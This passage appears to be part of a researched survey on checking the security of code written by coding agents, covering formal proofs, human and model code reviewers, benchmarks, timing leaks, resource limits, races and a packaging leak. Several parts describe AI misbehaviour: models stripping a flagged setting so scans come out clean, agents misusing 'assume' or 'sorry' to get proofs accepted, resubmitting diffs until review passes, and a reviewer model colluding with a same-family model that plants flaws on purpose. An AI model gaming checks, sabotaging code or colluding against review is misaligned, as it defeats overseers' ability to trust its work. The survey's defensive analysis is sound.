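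Some failures came from rules that were wrong for the task. In BaxBench, the remaining set, each program is a web server that has to accept connections from other machines, and one of Semgrep's rules flags the setting that allows this. Although instructed to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. Fewer attacks then succeeded because other machines could not connect to the servers. Human developers, by contrast, tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves the program working. Lunghi and colleagues suggest filtering out alerts that conflict with the task, or letting a model justify flagged code by pointing to the specification. Both approaches need a written specification.

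The study's results are also a reason to distrust clean scans. Comment, Steering and two versions of FDSP significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, but the share of working programs that the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two of them. The judge is imperfect, though human experts were no more consistent, agreeing with each other on only 33 of 50 programs. The study didn't cover agents or analysers that trace data across functions, either of which might do better.

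### Programs that come with a proof

For the strongest guarantee, whoever writes the code can also supply a proof that it meets the specification. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea, proof-carrying code, in 1996, for programs that users load into an operating system's kernel. It works in four steps:

1. The recipient publishes the rule that the code must obey.
2. The producer sends the code and a proof.
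3. The recipient's tool computes a formula from the code and the rule. If the formula is true, the code obeys the rule.
4. A small checker goes through the proof line by line and accepts the code only if the proof establishes that formula.

Suppose the rule for the document service is that the requesting user must own any document the service returns. The formulas for `load` and for diff A's `export` are roughly:

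```
load:      if not (doc.owner != user), then doc.owner == user
export:    doc.owner == req.user
```

The formula for `load` is true by simple logic, because the function continues only if the ownership check succeeds. The formula for `export` has no condition, so it would have to hold for every document and every user. It is false if Bob can ask for Alice's document, so no agent can prove it, however capable.

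The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone changes the code after writing the proof, the tool computes a new formula, and the old proof either fails or shows that the changed code is safe too. This suits coding agents, because a proof that the checker accepts is valid even if the agent that wrote it had bad intentions. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, since checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is hard or impossible.

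The main obstacle used to be writing proofs, and models now do much of that work. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. On the easier task of verifying finished Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates don't show which language is best. They are also a year old, and current models would probably score higher.

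These tasks come with a specification, and most are much smaller than a real application. Someone has to write the specification for the document service, and the rule about ownership isn't enough, because a service that refuses every request satisfies it. The specification also has to include "if the user owns the document, `download` returns it". Otherwise, an agent could get its proof accepted by writing a program that does nothing.

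That leaves people with two jobs. The first is to read the specification and decide whether it matches what they want. This is far less work than reading the code, but they can't delegate it entirely to the system that writes the program.

The second is to decide whether to trust the checker and the assumptions behind the proof. Lean has a small core that checks every proof. Dafny and Verus rely on a large SMT solver, so an error in the solver could let a false proof through. All three languages also let a programmer assume a statement without proving it, with `assume` in Dafny and Verus and `sorry` in Lean. An agent can misuse these just as it can misuse `declassify`, and a text search finds them just as easily. Assumptions about code outside the proof are harder to judge. A proof for `load` relies on `db.get` returning the right owner for each document. If the database wrongly lists Bob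 as the owner of Alice's document, the proof is still valid even though Bob can download the document.

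## What human and model reviewers can check

An analyser can show that code follows a rule, but somebody has to decide whether the rule is right. If the document service's customers are teams that share all their documents, the rule "a user sees only their own documents" is wrong, but a perfect analyser would still report every violation.

A reviewer can also compare a diff with the request behind it, which an analyser doesn't normally receive. Suppose someone asked the agent to "let users export their documents as PDFs". The word "their" limits the request to each user's own documents, but Diff A lets users export everybody's. If the request had been to give the support team access to customers' documents, leaving out the ownership check would be intentional. The reviewer should then ask why nothing checks that the user works in support.

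### How well people find security flaws

The most detailed evidence on which flaws people miss comes from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change needs a review. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 and found 516 in which a reviewer caught a security flaw. They also took 239 flaws that came to light later and traced them to 374 changes that reviewers had approved. The main types were very unevenly distributed:

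| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (the result depends on timing) | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

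Diff A has an access-control flaw and diff B an input-validation flaw, both types that reviewers mostly missed. Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer has to know. A call to a dangerous function is visible on its own line. But a reviewer can see what is wrong with `export` only by knowing that `load` checks ownership, and `export` doesn't refer to `load`.

The table doesn't give detection rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed flaws separately. The first row is probably exaggerated. If a reviewer objects to a dangerous function, that counts as catching a flaw, but if nobody objects, the flaw may later be recorded as the memory error it caused. The access-control row is harder to explain away, since the search for caught flaws included words like "permission" and "privilege".

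Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change touched many directories, and more likely to catch it when they had often reviewed the same file before. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Reviewers with more overall experience missed more flaws, perhaps because they had more reviews to do or got the harder ones.

Reviewers may also miss security flaws because they aren't looking for them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in an experiment with 150 developers, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. (Their paper, *Less Is More*, is unrelated to the one of the same name that discusses QLCoder.) Everyone reviewed the same change, which contained two flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. One group received no special instructions,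 and another was asked to focus on security. Two more groups received the same request and a checklist.

Developers who were asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the flaws. The checklists did not significantly improve on this, even when the researchers wrote a short one for this change and these flaws. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) also describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Many developers missed a well-known and easily spotted flaw, but a significant share of them found it once the researchers told them it was there.

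Asking reviewers to focus on security takes one sentence, but the developers in the experiment reviewed only one change. Developers who saw the same sentence on every diff would probably stop noticing it. It is likely to work better if it appears only on the few diffs where an analyser has found a change to something sensitive.

### How reviewers treat security work by agents

Two studies from 2026 look at what happens when coding agents submit security-related diffs. Both use the same 33,596 diffs, which five agents submitted to open-source projects, mostly in 2025. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, read the candidates and kept the 1,293 diffs whose stated purpose is to improve security. Diff A wouldn't be among them, because its description would mention only PDFs.

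Projects merged 61.5% of the security diffs that had reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the others. This looks like a strong effect of security, but the figures for each agent show much less of one:

| Agent | Security diffs merged | Other diffs merged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% |
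| All five | 61.5% | 77.3% |

The overall gap is wider than the gap for any single agent because Codex's work makes up most of the "other" column but not the security column. Codex wrote about two-thirds of all the diffs. Projects merged most of its diffs, but only 1.3% of them concerned security.

Diff size also explains much of the gap in merge rates between security diffs and others. Siddiq and colleagues used description length as a rough measure of size, and found no significant difference among diffs with descriptions of up to 69 words. Among diffs with longer descriptions, projects merged 53% of security diffs and 60% of the rest.

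People's security diffs in the same projects did better, at 79%, though this was below the 84% for their other diffs. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially wary of security changes by agents. That may be true, but the comparison with people doesn't adjust for size or for the mix of agents.

The median time from submission to decision was 3.9 hours for security diffs and about 7 minutes for others. For Codex, the medians were about 4 minutes and 1 minute. A minute is too short to review a substantial change, although whoever started the agent may have read its code before submitting it.

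*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower filter, which left 675 diffs, and examined why projects rejected 219 of them. Nobody gave a reason in 39% of these cases, and another 12% closed after a period of inactivity. The most common technical reason, at 10.5%, was that the change introduced bugs or broke other code. Missing or failing tests and code style accounted for 4% each, and open distrust of AI-written code for 2%. The study had no separate category for security flaws, though some may be among the bugs.

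Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change, and it raised new alerts on 104 of the 675 diffs. Adding up the figures for the five agents gives new alerts on 51 of the 354 merged diffs (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%), so the reviewers' decisions were almost unrelated to the alerts. The researchers take this as a sign that flawed code gets through review. But they didn't confirm the alerts, and reviewers may have been right to ignore many of them.

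The submitter's record predicted the outcome much better. Projects were far more likely to accept a diff from someone whose earlier diffs they had mostly merged. Relying on a submitter's record is a sensible shortcut with human colleagues, but an agent's record on routine changes is weak evidence about its next change to a permission check.

### From CriticGPT to a deployed reviewer

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, was an early attempt to train a model to review code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded the model for critiques like those they preferred.

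CriticGPT commented on a flaw much like the one in diff B. ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside `/safedir`, and the function checked whether the path started with that text. CriticGPT's comment was that a folder with a similar name would pass. For example, `/safedir-private/keys` starts with `/safedir` but lies outside it.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per task. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases. However, CriticGPT also reported many more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

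The code in these tests was short and came without other files, unlike a diff to a large application. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's later reviewer, which can search the whole repository and run code. Most earlier model reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few lines around it. With diff B, OpenAI's reviewer could follow the calls back to `download` and try the function with `../private/keys`.

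In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than with the diff alone. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

OpenAI trains its code-writing models with a separate checker from the reviewer it deploys. During training, a false alarm does little harm, so the checker can be oversensitive, and it can also use extra information about the task. The deployed reviewer often has to infer what the author intended from incomplete instructions, and it loses developers' trust if it gets this wrong.

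By October 2025, the deployed reviewer was handling more than 100,000 diffs a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the diffs that Codex wrote entirely on its own in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. For comments on human-written diffs, the figure was 53%. These are OpenAI's own numbers, and a change doesn't prove that the comment was right. Authors often use Codex to respond to comments, and an agent may change the code simply to comply with a comment.

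Trębacz and colleagues also reduced the reviewer's computation step by step and counted how many human-confirmed bugs it still found. Even a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code was enough to find a large share of the serious bugs. But as computation fell, the share of known bugs found dropped faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Cutting review to save money would therefore reduce bug detection most in Codex-written code, which possibly nobody else has read.

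### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's reviewer doesn't report everything it suspects. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment, where p is the probability that the comment is right:

```
value = p × (cost saved)
        − (cost of checking the comment)
        − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)
```

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm costs another 10 because the developer loses their train of thought. The comment is worth making if:

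```
60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) > 0
          70p − 15  > 0
                 p  > 15/70, or about 21%
```

So the reviewer should speak up even if it is probably wrong, as long as it is right more than about one time in five. In general, the threshold is the cost of checking plus the cost of a false alarm, divided by the cost saved plus the cost of a false alarm. The cost saved makes an enormous difference:

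| What the comment might prevent | Time saved | Comment if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in a private notebook | 2 minutes | never worth making |
| An ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 21% |
| A bug that takes a working day to fix later | 8 hours | 3% |
| A leak of customers' documents | 100 hours | 0.25% |

The typo isn't worth a comment even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes longer than the typo would ever cost.

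Taken literally, the last row means that a reviewer should report a possible leak even if 399 out of 400 such reports are wrong. Developers would stop reading long before the 400th. The formula assigns a fixed harm to each false alarm, but each one also makes people less likely to read the next comment, which may be correct. A single low threshold for all comments would therefore lead developers to miss real problems that the reviewer had reported.

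Security review still needs a different setting from general review, because a missed flaw can do much more harm. One option is to send the less certain security comments to specialists who expect false alarms, as Facebook does with some of Zoncolan's alerts. Another is to make comments quicker to check. If the reviewer can write a test in which Bob tries to download Alice's document, a successful download confirms the flaw in seconds. OpenAI also lets teams adjust the setting through an instruction file in the repository, so a team could ask for every suspected permissions flaw but only the most certain comments about anything else.

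The 46% figure doesn't show whether OpenAI has chosen the right threshold, because it is an average over the comments the reviewer made. The right threshold depends on how often the comments the reviewer held back would have been correct.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose a model reviewer blocks diff A because `to_pdf` could run out of memory on a huge document. The agent adds a size limit and resubmits, and the reviewer approves, but Bob can still export Alice's documents. A test that counts only blocked diffs would record the first review as a success.

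Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, built a benchmark, MalPR-Bench, to measure this. It contains 89 diffs that introduce a known vulnerability or leave one open, and 50 harmless ones. For each vulnerable diff, the researchers wrote down in advance what a correct review has to say. They then score the review on three questions:

- V: does it block the diff?
- I: does it identify the vulnerability that makes the diff unsafe?
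- E: does it also support this with the right evidence from the code?

A review succeeds fully only if the answer to all three is yes.

Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard. PRGuard first uses fixed rules to gather code related to the change, then a model proposes possible vulnerabilities. A separate call to the model tests each proposal against the code, and a fixed rule turns the results into a verdict. This version of PRGuard ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

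On the 31 vulnerable diffs that both systems reviewed, CodeRabbit blocked more but identified fewer of the vulnerabilities. The total hides a large difference between two groups of cases, though. PRGuard itself, running on GPT-5.5, had discovered 12 of the vulnerabilities, while the other 19 came from the histories of other projects:

| Cases | Reviewer | Blocked | Identified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
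| 19 from project histories | CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| | PRGuard | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 12 that PRGuard discovered | CodeRabbit | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| | PRGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All 31 | CodeRabbit | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| | PRGuard | 22 | 22 | 19 |

PRGuard's advantage comes entirely from the vulnerabilities it had originally found. On the other 19, the two systems identified the same number, and CodeRabbit did better on the full measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't rank the systems in general because of how the vulnerabilities were selected.

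The result about verdicts is more convincing. In eight of the 24 cases where CodeRabbit blocked a change, it missed the vulnerability that mattered. In one real codebase, a new function let users resume a saved run by sending its number, without checking that the run belonged to their project. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the web page displayed secrets.

Missing checks were the hardest to diagnose. CodeRabbit and PRGuard each blocked 9 of the 14 diffs with a missing check, but CodeRabbit identified the vulnerability in only 3, compared with 9 for PRGuard. CodeRabbit also identified none of the 7 vulnerabilities whose evidence lay outside the files the diff touched. A missing check has no line to point to, so the reviewer has to find another function that does the same job and has the check, such as `download`, which has the check that `export` lacks.

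Access to the repository helps a reviewer make this comparison but doesn't guarantee it. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues gave a Codex agent full access to the code and had it review each of seven vulnerable diffs twice. For three of the diffs, the crucial evidence was in similar code with no direct connection to the change. The agent blocked the change in four of the six reviews of these diffs, but never for the right reason.

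The verdicts also vary by chance. When the researchers ran PRGuard a second time on 44 vulnerable diffs, up to a quarter of the verdicts changed, depending on the underlying model. An agent that can resubmit the same diff until it passes review would sometimes succeed without fixing anything.

### Does a model share its own blind spots?

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code as separate tasks. The same mistaken assumption could therefore introduce a flaw and keep the review from catching it, as could also happen when a model infers the rules for its own code.

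A second review helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss only 9%, but if they always miss the same flaws, both miss 30% and the second review adds nothing. Two models from one family presumably lie somewhere in between.

OpenAI's reviewer finds a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and fewer of its comments on Codex's code lead to changes. This is some reason for concern, but Codex's bugs may be harder for anyone to find, and people may give less attention to comments on code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code.

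However, their test couldn't have revealed bugs that every version of the reviewer overlooks, because the known bugs came from comments by an earlier version that people had then confirmed.

A model can still find some of the mistakes made by a related model. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model, yet CriticGPT found errors that ChatGPT had made. The way a model searches also strongly affects what it finds. In the study by Duarte and colleagues, a model that missed most access-control flaws when it explored freely found many more when it examined one route at a time. It could evidently recognise those additional flaws but hadn't checked for them. Braz and colleagues' experiment suggests that people also miss flaws they are able to recognise.

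Shared blind spots are therefore probably a bigger problem when a flaw comes from a false belief, such as a wrong idea of what a library does, than when it comes from an oversight, such as a forgotten ownership check. A fair test would take flaws that were not first found by a model, such as those exposed by real attacks, and give them to reviewers from the model family that wrote the code and from other families. Until someone runs that test, using a reviewer model from another company is an easy precaution.

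The objection is stronger if a model introduces flaws on purpose, because another copy of the model reviewing the code might recognise the flaw and let it pass. OpenAI watches for signs that the model has learned to get around its checks, but Trębacz and colleagues concede that they have no clean way to measure this. An analyser with fixed rules can't collude with the model that wrote the code, which is a good reason to keep one even if a model reviewer finds more flaws.

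### The danger of a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. Some invented numbers show why this can go unnoticed. Suppose that 100 diffs contain a flaw, 80 of them an ordinary bug and 20 a permissions flaw. People catch 50% of the bugs and 30% of the permissions flaws, while a model catches 90% and 10%:

| Who reviews | Bugs missed | Permissions flaws missed | Total missed |
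|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| Model only | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Both, independently | 4 | about 13 | about 17 |

A team that replaced its human reviewers with the model would miss half as many flaws overall, but more permissions flaws than before. Permissions flaws rarely cause problems for honest users, so the team might not find out about one until someone exploited it.

OpenAI reports that fewer merged diffs now need a later bug fix. This is encouraging for ordinary bugs but is little evidence about flaws that nobody has noticed. A model's review would be easier to judge if it listed what the model had examined, such as "compared `export` with `download`", instead of only reporting that the model found no problems.

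### Who should check what

Analysers are best at applying a known rule to every diff, while models can look for what the rules leave out. People are needed where the answer depends on what the organisation wants:

| Property | Analyser | Model reviewer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only `load` may call `db.get` | Checks every diff | Looks for other ways to reach the database | Approves the rule and the check inside `load` |
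| No untrusted data reaches a sink | Traces the flows | Suggests missing sources and sinks, tries out attacks | Approves each new sanitizer |
| Nobody gains access through a policy change | Finds a request that the new policy newly allows | Explains the request in plain words | Decides whether to allow it |
| The ownership check is the right one | Checks it once someone has written the rule | Compares functions that do similar jobs | Decides who should have access |
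| Secrets don't influence public results | Checks labels or compares pairs of runs | Looks for secrets without a label | Approves each `declassify` |
| The diff does what the request asked | Cannot check this | Compares the diff with the request | Settles unclear or sensitive cases |

Most diffs would need no human decision under this arrangement. When one does, the reviewer should get a specific question rather than a general request to review the code. For diff A, the question would be "May every user export every document?"

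## Security properties that resist automated checking

An analyser can enforce the rule "only `load` may call `db.get`" on every diff at almost no cost. The rule is so cheap to check because it meets four conditions:

- Stated: someone has written the rule precisely enough for a tool to apply it.
- Local: a tool can check it one function at a time, using at most the summaries of the functions called.
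- Single-run: one run of the program is enough to prove a violation.
- Visible: whether the rule holds depends only on code that the analyser reads.

The rule that diff B breaks, "no untrusted data reaches a file path", is close to being locally checkable. The data flows through three functions, but function summaries let the analyser check each step locally, and it uses library models in place of code it doesn't read.

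Many security properties fail at least one condition. Checking them is still possible, but it is slower, less reliable or more dependent on people. The best remedies usually involve changing the rule or the program until the missing condition holds.

### Business logic

Business logic means the rules particular to one application, such as how a player earns points or who may refund an order. In DryRun Security's study, all three coding agents built a racing game whose server accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the player's own computer, according to Help Net Security. A minimal version looks like this:

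```
finish_race(req):
    player = players.get(req.user)
    player.best = max(player.best, req.score)
```

This code breaks no general rule. Bob has logged in, he changes only his own record, and nothing he sends ends up in a command or a file path. But the score comes from a program on Bob's computer, and he can alter that program to send any score he likes.

The only real difficulty is that the property isn't stated. Suppose the team adds a function, `replay`, that recalculates the score from the player's recorded moves, and writes the rule "no value from a request may reach `best` except through `replay`". Ordinary taint analysis then finds the flaw, with `req.score` as the source, `best` as the sink and `replay` as the sanitizer.

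Coding agents also do better where a general rule exists. When the security company Tenzai tested five agents, SecurityWeek reports, no application had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. But all five wrote code that let an attacker make the server send requests to any address, and which addresses are legitimate depends on the application.

A model can try to work out the unwritten rules. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 132 real business-logic flaws in open-source software. One was in Graylog, a log-management program. Ordinary users were supposed to be able to create access tokens, which let a program act on a user's behalf, only for their own accounts. The faulty function took the token owner's name from the request but checked only the requester's permissions. Any user could therefore request a token in an administrator's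 name and act as the administrator. Creating a token is a normal operation, and the server's response looks the same whether the token is for the user's own account or someone else's.

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent caused the violation in the running application. This avoids a problem that *Antaeus* (2026) describes, in which a tool flags the right function for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues also removed product names and other clues, because agents can recall published flaws instead of finding them. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%.

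With 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, the best of six agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded 23% of the time. Access to the source code helped every agent somewhat (Opus 4.8 succeeded 27% of the time with it and 20% without). Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws.

More time and money made little difference. The researchers retested ten flaws that no agent had found, allowing an hour and $50 per attempt and adding two newer models. Eight of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those eight would have fitted within the original limits. Safety filters blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, so the benchmark has no result for it.

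Agents failed most often because they never worked out the rule, which accounted for 35% of failures overall and 59% for Opus 4.8. In Gitea, which hosts software projects, a collaborator with read-only access must not be able to obtain an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 found four other genuine defects there but never realised that the release was off limits. The benchmark counted this as a failure, so its success rates understate how useful the agents are. The figure for Opus 4.8 suggests that as agents get better at searching, not knowing the rule becomes the main obstacle. If so, a team would probably gain more from writing down a page of rules than from running longer searches, though the study didn't test this.

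Results are better for smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain. *LogicScan* (2026) describes a model-based tool that found 83% of the flawed functions in the Web3Bugs collection. About two-thirds of the tool's alarms were correct, compared with fewer than one in five for a language model without it. Contracts of the same type tend to follow similar rules, which probably makes those rules easier to infer than those of an ordinary application.

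Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies and concluded that some problems specific to an application's field still need a person. For business logic, the person mainly supplies the rule that the code must follow.

### Timing leaks

Suppose a service compares a secret access code with a guess of the same length:

```
same(secret, guess):
    for i in positions(secret):
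        if secret[i] != guess[i]: return false
    return true
```

The result reveals only whether the guess is right, which the service has to reveal anyway. But the function stops at the first wrong letter, so its running time reveals how many letters at the start are right. If the code has eight lower-case letters, blind guessing takes up to 26⁸ attempts, or about 209 billion. If Bob can measure the time precisely, he can find the letters one at a time in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts. Real measurements are noisy, so he would have to repeat each one many times, but he would still need only a small fraction of the attempts that blind guessing takes.

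A program can leak secrets through its running time. Detecting such a leak requires comparing the times of at least two runs. Checking the source code alone isn't enough to rule one out, because the running time also depends on the processor and on the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions.

Cryptographers deal with the first problem by checking a stricter rule, known as the constant-time policy. No branch and no memory address may depend on a secret. This version of `same` follows it:

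```
same(secret, guess):
    diff = 0
    for i in positions(secret):
        diff = diff | (secret[i] ^ guess[i])
    return diff == 0
```

The operation `^` gives 0 if the two letters match, and `|` keeps `diff` from returning to 0 after a mismatch. The loop always goes through every letter. An analyser can check the policy by tracking which values depend on the secret, without timing the code.

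Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, describe four kinds of checker:

| Kind | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Reasons about every run from the code | Can prove that there is no leak, but may raise many false alarms |
| Dynamic | Runs the program and tracks the secret | Misses leaks in code that the run doesn't reach |
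| Symbolic | Follows paths with symbols in place of actual values | Covers a limited number of paths |
| Statistical | Measures running times for different secrets | Can't prove that there is no leak, or show where one is |

The researchers applied four such tools to 302 versions of 15 digital signature schemes. These were entries in a competition by the US standards institute NIST for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The researchers reported the 26 most serious problems, and developers have fixed five of them. On a small subset they checked by hand, all the alarms from the symbolic tool, BINSEC/REL2, were real violations of the policy, while 67% of those from the dynamic tool, TIMECOP, were false. TIMECOP was faster and covered more of the code, so it makes sense to run it first and use BINSEC/REL2 to confirm its alarms.

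Some false alarms come from marking too much as secret. A secret key often contains public parts, and a tool that treats the whole key as secret reports harmless branches on those parts. Even a real violation may be harmless. For example, some schemes generate random-looking values from a secret until one is suitable. The number of attempts affects the running time but usually reveals nothing useful to an attacker.

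The compiler can undo the protection. Constant-time code often uses arithmetic to choose between two values:

```
mask = all ones if bit == 1, otherwise all zeros
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

Arithmetic can select x if the secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0, without a branch. But a modern compiler can recognise this choice and replace the arithmetic with a branch, which is sometimes faster.

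In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often compilers introduce leaks that aren't in the source code. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of two common compilers, and ran the resulting programs with different keys. After filtering out problems already in the source code, they found at least one branch that depended on a secret in 7.5% of 5,716 compiled programs, and at least one memory access that did in 6.4%. Some of these leaks were in HACL*, a library whose source code has been formally proven free of them, because the proof didn't cover the compiler's changes. The study didn't test whether attackers could exploit the leaks, and some may be harmless.

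Newer compilers seemed to cause more of these problems than older ones, probably because they optimise more aggressively. Upgrading the compiler can therefore bring back a leak even if the source code hasn't changed, so a team has to check the compiled program again after each upgrade.

Special compilers can help. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes one that tracks secrets through the program and removes timing differences as it compiles, and others come with a proof that they preserve the constant-time policy. But Schneider and colleagues point out that such compilers support few processors and that people rarely use them.

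The processor can cause leaks too. On many processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, which the KyberSlash attack exploited. Some calculations also heat the chip more than others, making it slow down to cool off, and an attacker can measure the slowdown. A checker can add a rule against dividing secret numbers, as BINSEC/REL2 does, but someone has to know about each effect first. *DALC-CT* (2026) points out that even the most reliable tools work with a simplified picture of the hardware. Measuring the finished program on the actual machine is the only method here that covers effects nobody has thought of.

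Most applications can avoid the problem by using a good cryptographic library to handle secrets. The rule "Compare secrets only with the library's comparison function" meets all four conditions, and the library's developers do the hard checking once for all the applications that use it.

### Resource exhaustion

Suppose a coding agent adds a page that lists a user's documents and lets the request determine how many to load:

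```
list_docs(req):
    return db.find(owner = req.user, limit = req.limit)
```

A user who has stored many documents can request them all at once, and the server may run out of memory and stop working for everyone. Flaws like this were the largest group in Theori's study, with 93 of 434 findings.

A request clearly needs a limit on how many documents it can load, but the right number isn't in the code. Suppose each document takes up 1 megabyte of memory and the server handles 50 requests at the same time. With a limit of 100 documents, the requests need up to 5 gigabytes in total, which is safe on a server with 8 gigabytes and unsafe on one with 4. If the company moves the service to a cheaper machine with less memory, the code can become vulnerable even though no one has changed it. Andrew Wesie of Theori makes the same point in Help Net Security, saying that a model needs information about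 how many requests per second the system should handle.

The same uncertainty makes alarms hard to judge. Xint rates most of these findings high-severity but cautions that an attacker often has to fill the database first, so the ratings are an upper limit on the real harm.

The practical remedy is to check separately whether the code enforces a limit and whether that limit is set correctly. Taint analysis can check the first by treating `req.limit` as a source, `db.find` as a sink and `min(req.limit, MAX_DOCS)` as a sanitizer. The right value for `MAX_DOCS` depends on the deployment, so the team can check it by load-testing the real system. Keeping all such numbers in one file makes them easy to review when the hardware changes.

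The first half alone would catch a good deal. In DryRun's study, the agents wrote rate-limiting code in every application but never connected it. An analyser can find this by checking whether every path from an entry point passes through the limiter, as it does for permission checks.

### Races between a check and its use

A program has a race if its result depends on the order in which concurrent operations happen. In a data race, two threads use the same memory at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing makes them take turns. The usual protection is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time.

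Compositional analysis can look for data races without going through every order in which two threads can interleave. Two requests with ten steps each can run in 184,756 different orders. Instead, for each function, an analyser can record which shared variables the function reads or changes, which locks it holds while doing so, and which thread it runs on. It then looks for two accesses to the same variable that could happen on different threads without a common lock.

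RacerD, an analysis within Infer, looks for data races. Its designers gave up on proving that a program has none, and instead proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real ones. Facebook's engineers used RacerD while converting the company's Android app from one thread to many. In the year to March 2018, they fixed more than 2,500 of the data races it reported, about half of all its reports. Over the same year, Facebook knew of only three data races in its Android code that RacerD had missed, all because of errors in the tool.

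A program without data races can still break a permission rule. Suppose the document service lets owners choose who may edit a document, and Alice removes Bob while he is saving a change:

```
Bob's request                     Alice's request

may_edit(Bob, 7)?   yes
                                  remove_editor(Bob, 7)
db.save(7, text)
```

Bob's text replaces Alice's after he has lost permission to edit. The database carries out each operation separately and in full, so there is no data race and RacerD would report nothing. The gap between the permission check and the write may last only milliseconds, but Bob can widen it by sending the text slowly if the service checks permission before it has received all of the text.

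The rule "a user may edit a document only while they are an editor" is stated, and a record of this one run proves that it was broken. But checking the code against the rule requires looking beyond Bob's function, which is correct if nothing else runs between its two steps. That depends on every other function that can change the list of editors. Ordinary tests rarely catch such flaws because they usually run one request at a time. Races of all kinds accounted for 30 of Theori's 434 findings.

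One remedy is to combine the check and its use into a single operation:

```
db.save_if_editor(req.user, req.id, req.text)
```

The database now checks the list of editors and saves the text in one indivisible step, so Alice's request can't come between them. If the team also forbids calling `db.save` directly, a text search can find every direct call, and nobody has to think about interleavings. This works less well when the check and the use involve different systems, such as a database and a payment company, because no single operation covers both.

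### Configuration and packaging

A program can be free of flaws and still leak secrets through the files shipped with it. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a new version of Claude Code, its coding agent. The package included a source map, a file that links the compressed code users receive to the original code developers write. This source map contained the original code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files.

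Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, attributes the leak to a missing or incomplete list of files to exclude from the package and a known bug in Bun that produced source maps when it shouldn't have. Xie presents this as a failure of vibe coding because the head of Claude Code had said that Claude wrote all of his contributions. That statement doesn't establish whether Claude wrote the packaging rules, and people forgot to exclude files long before coding agents existed.

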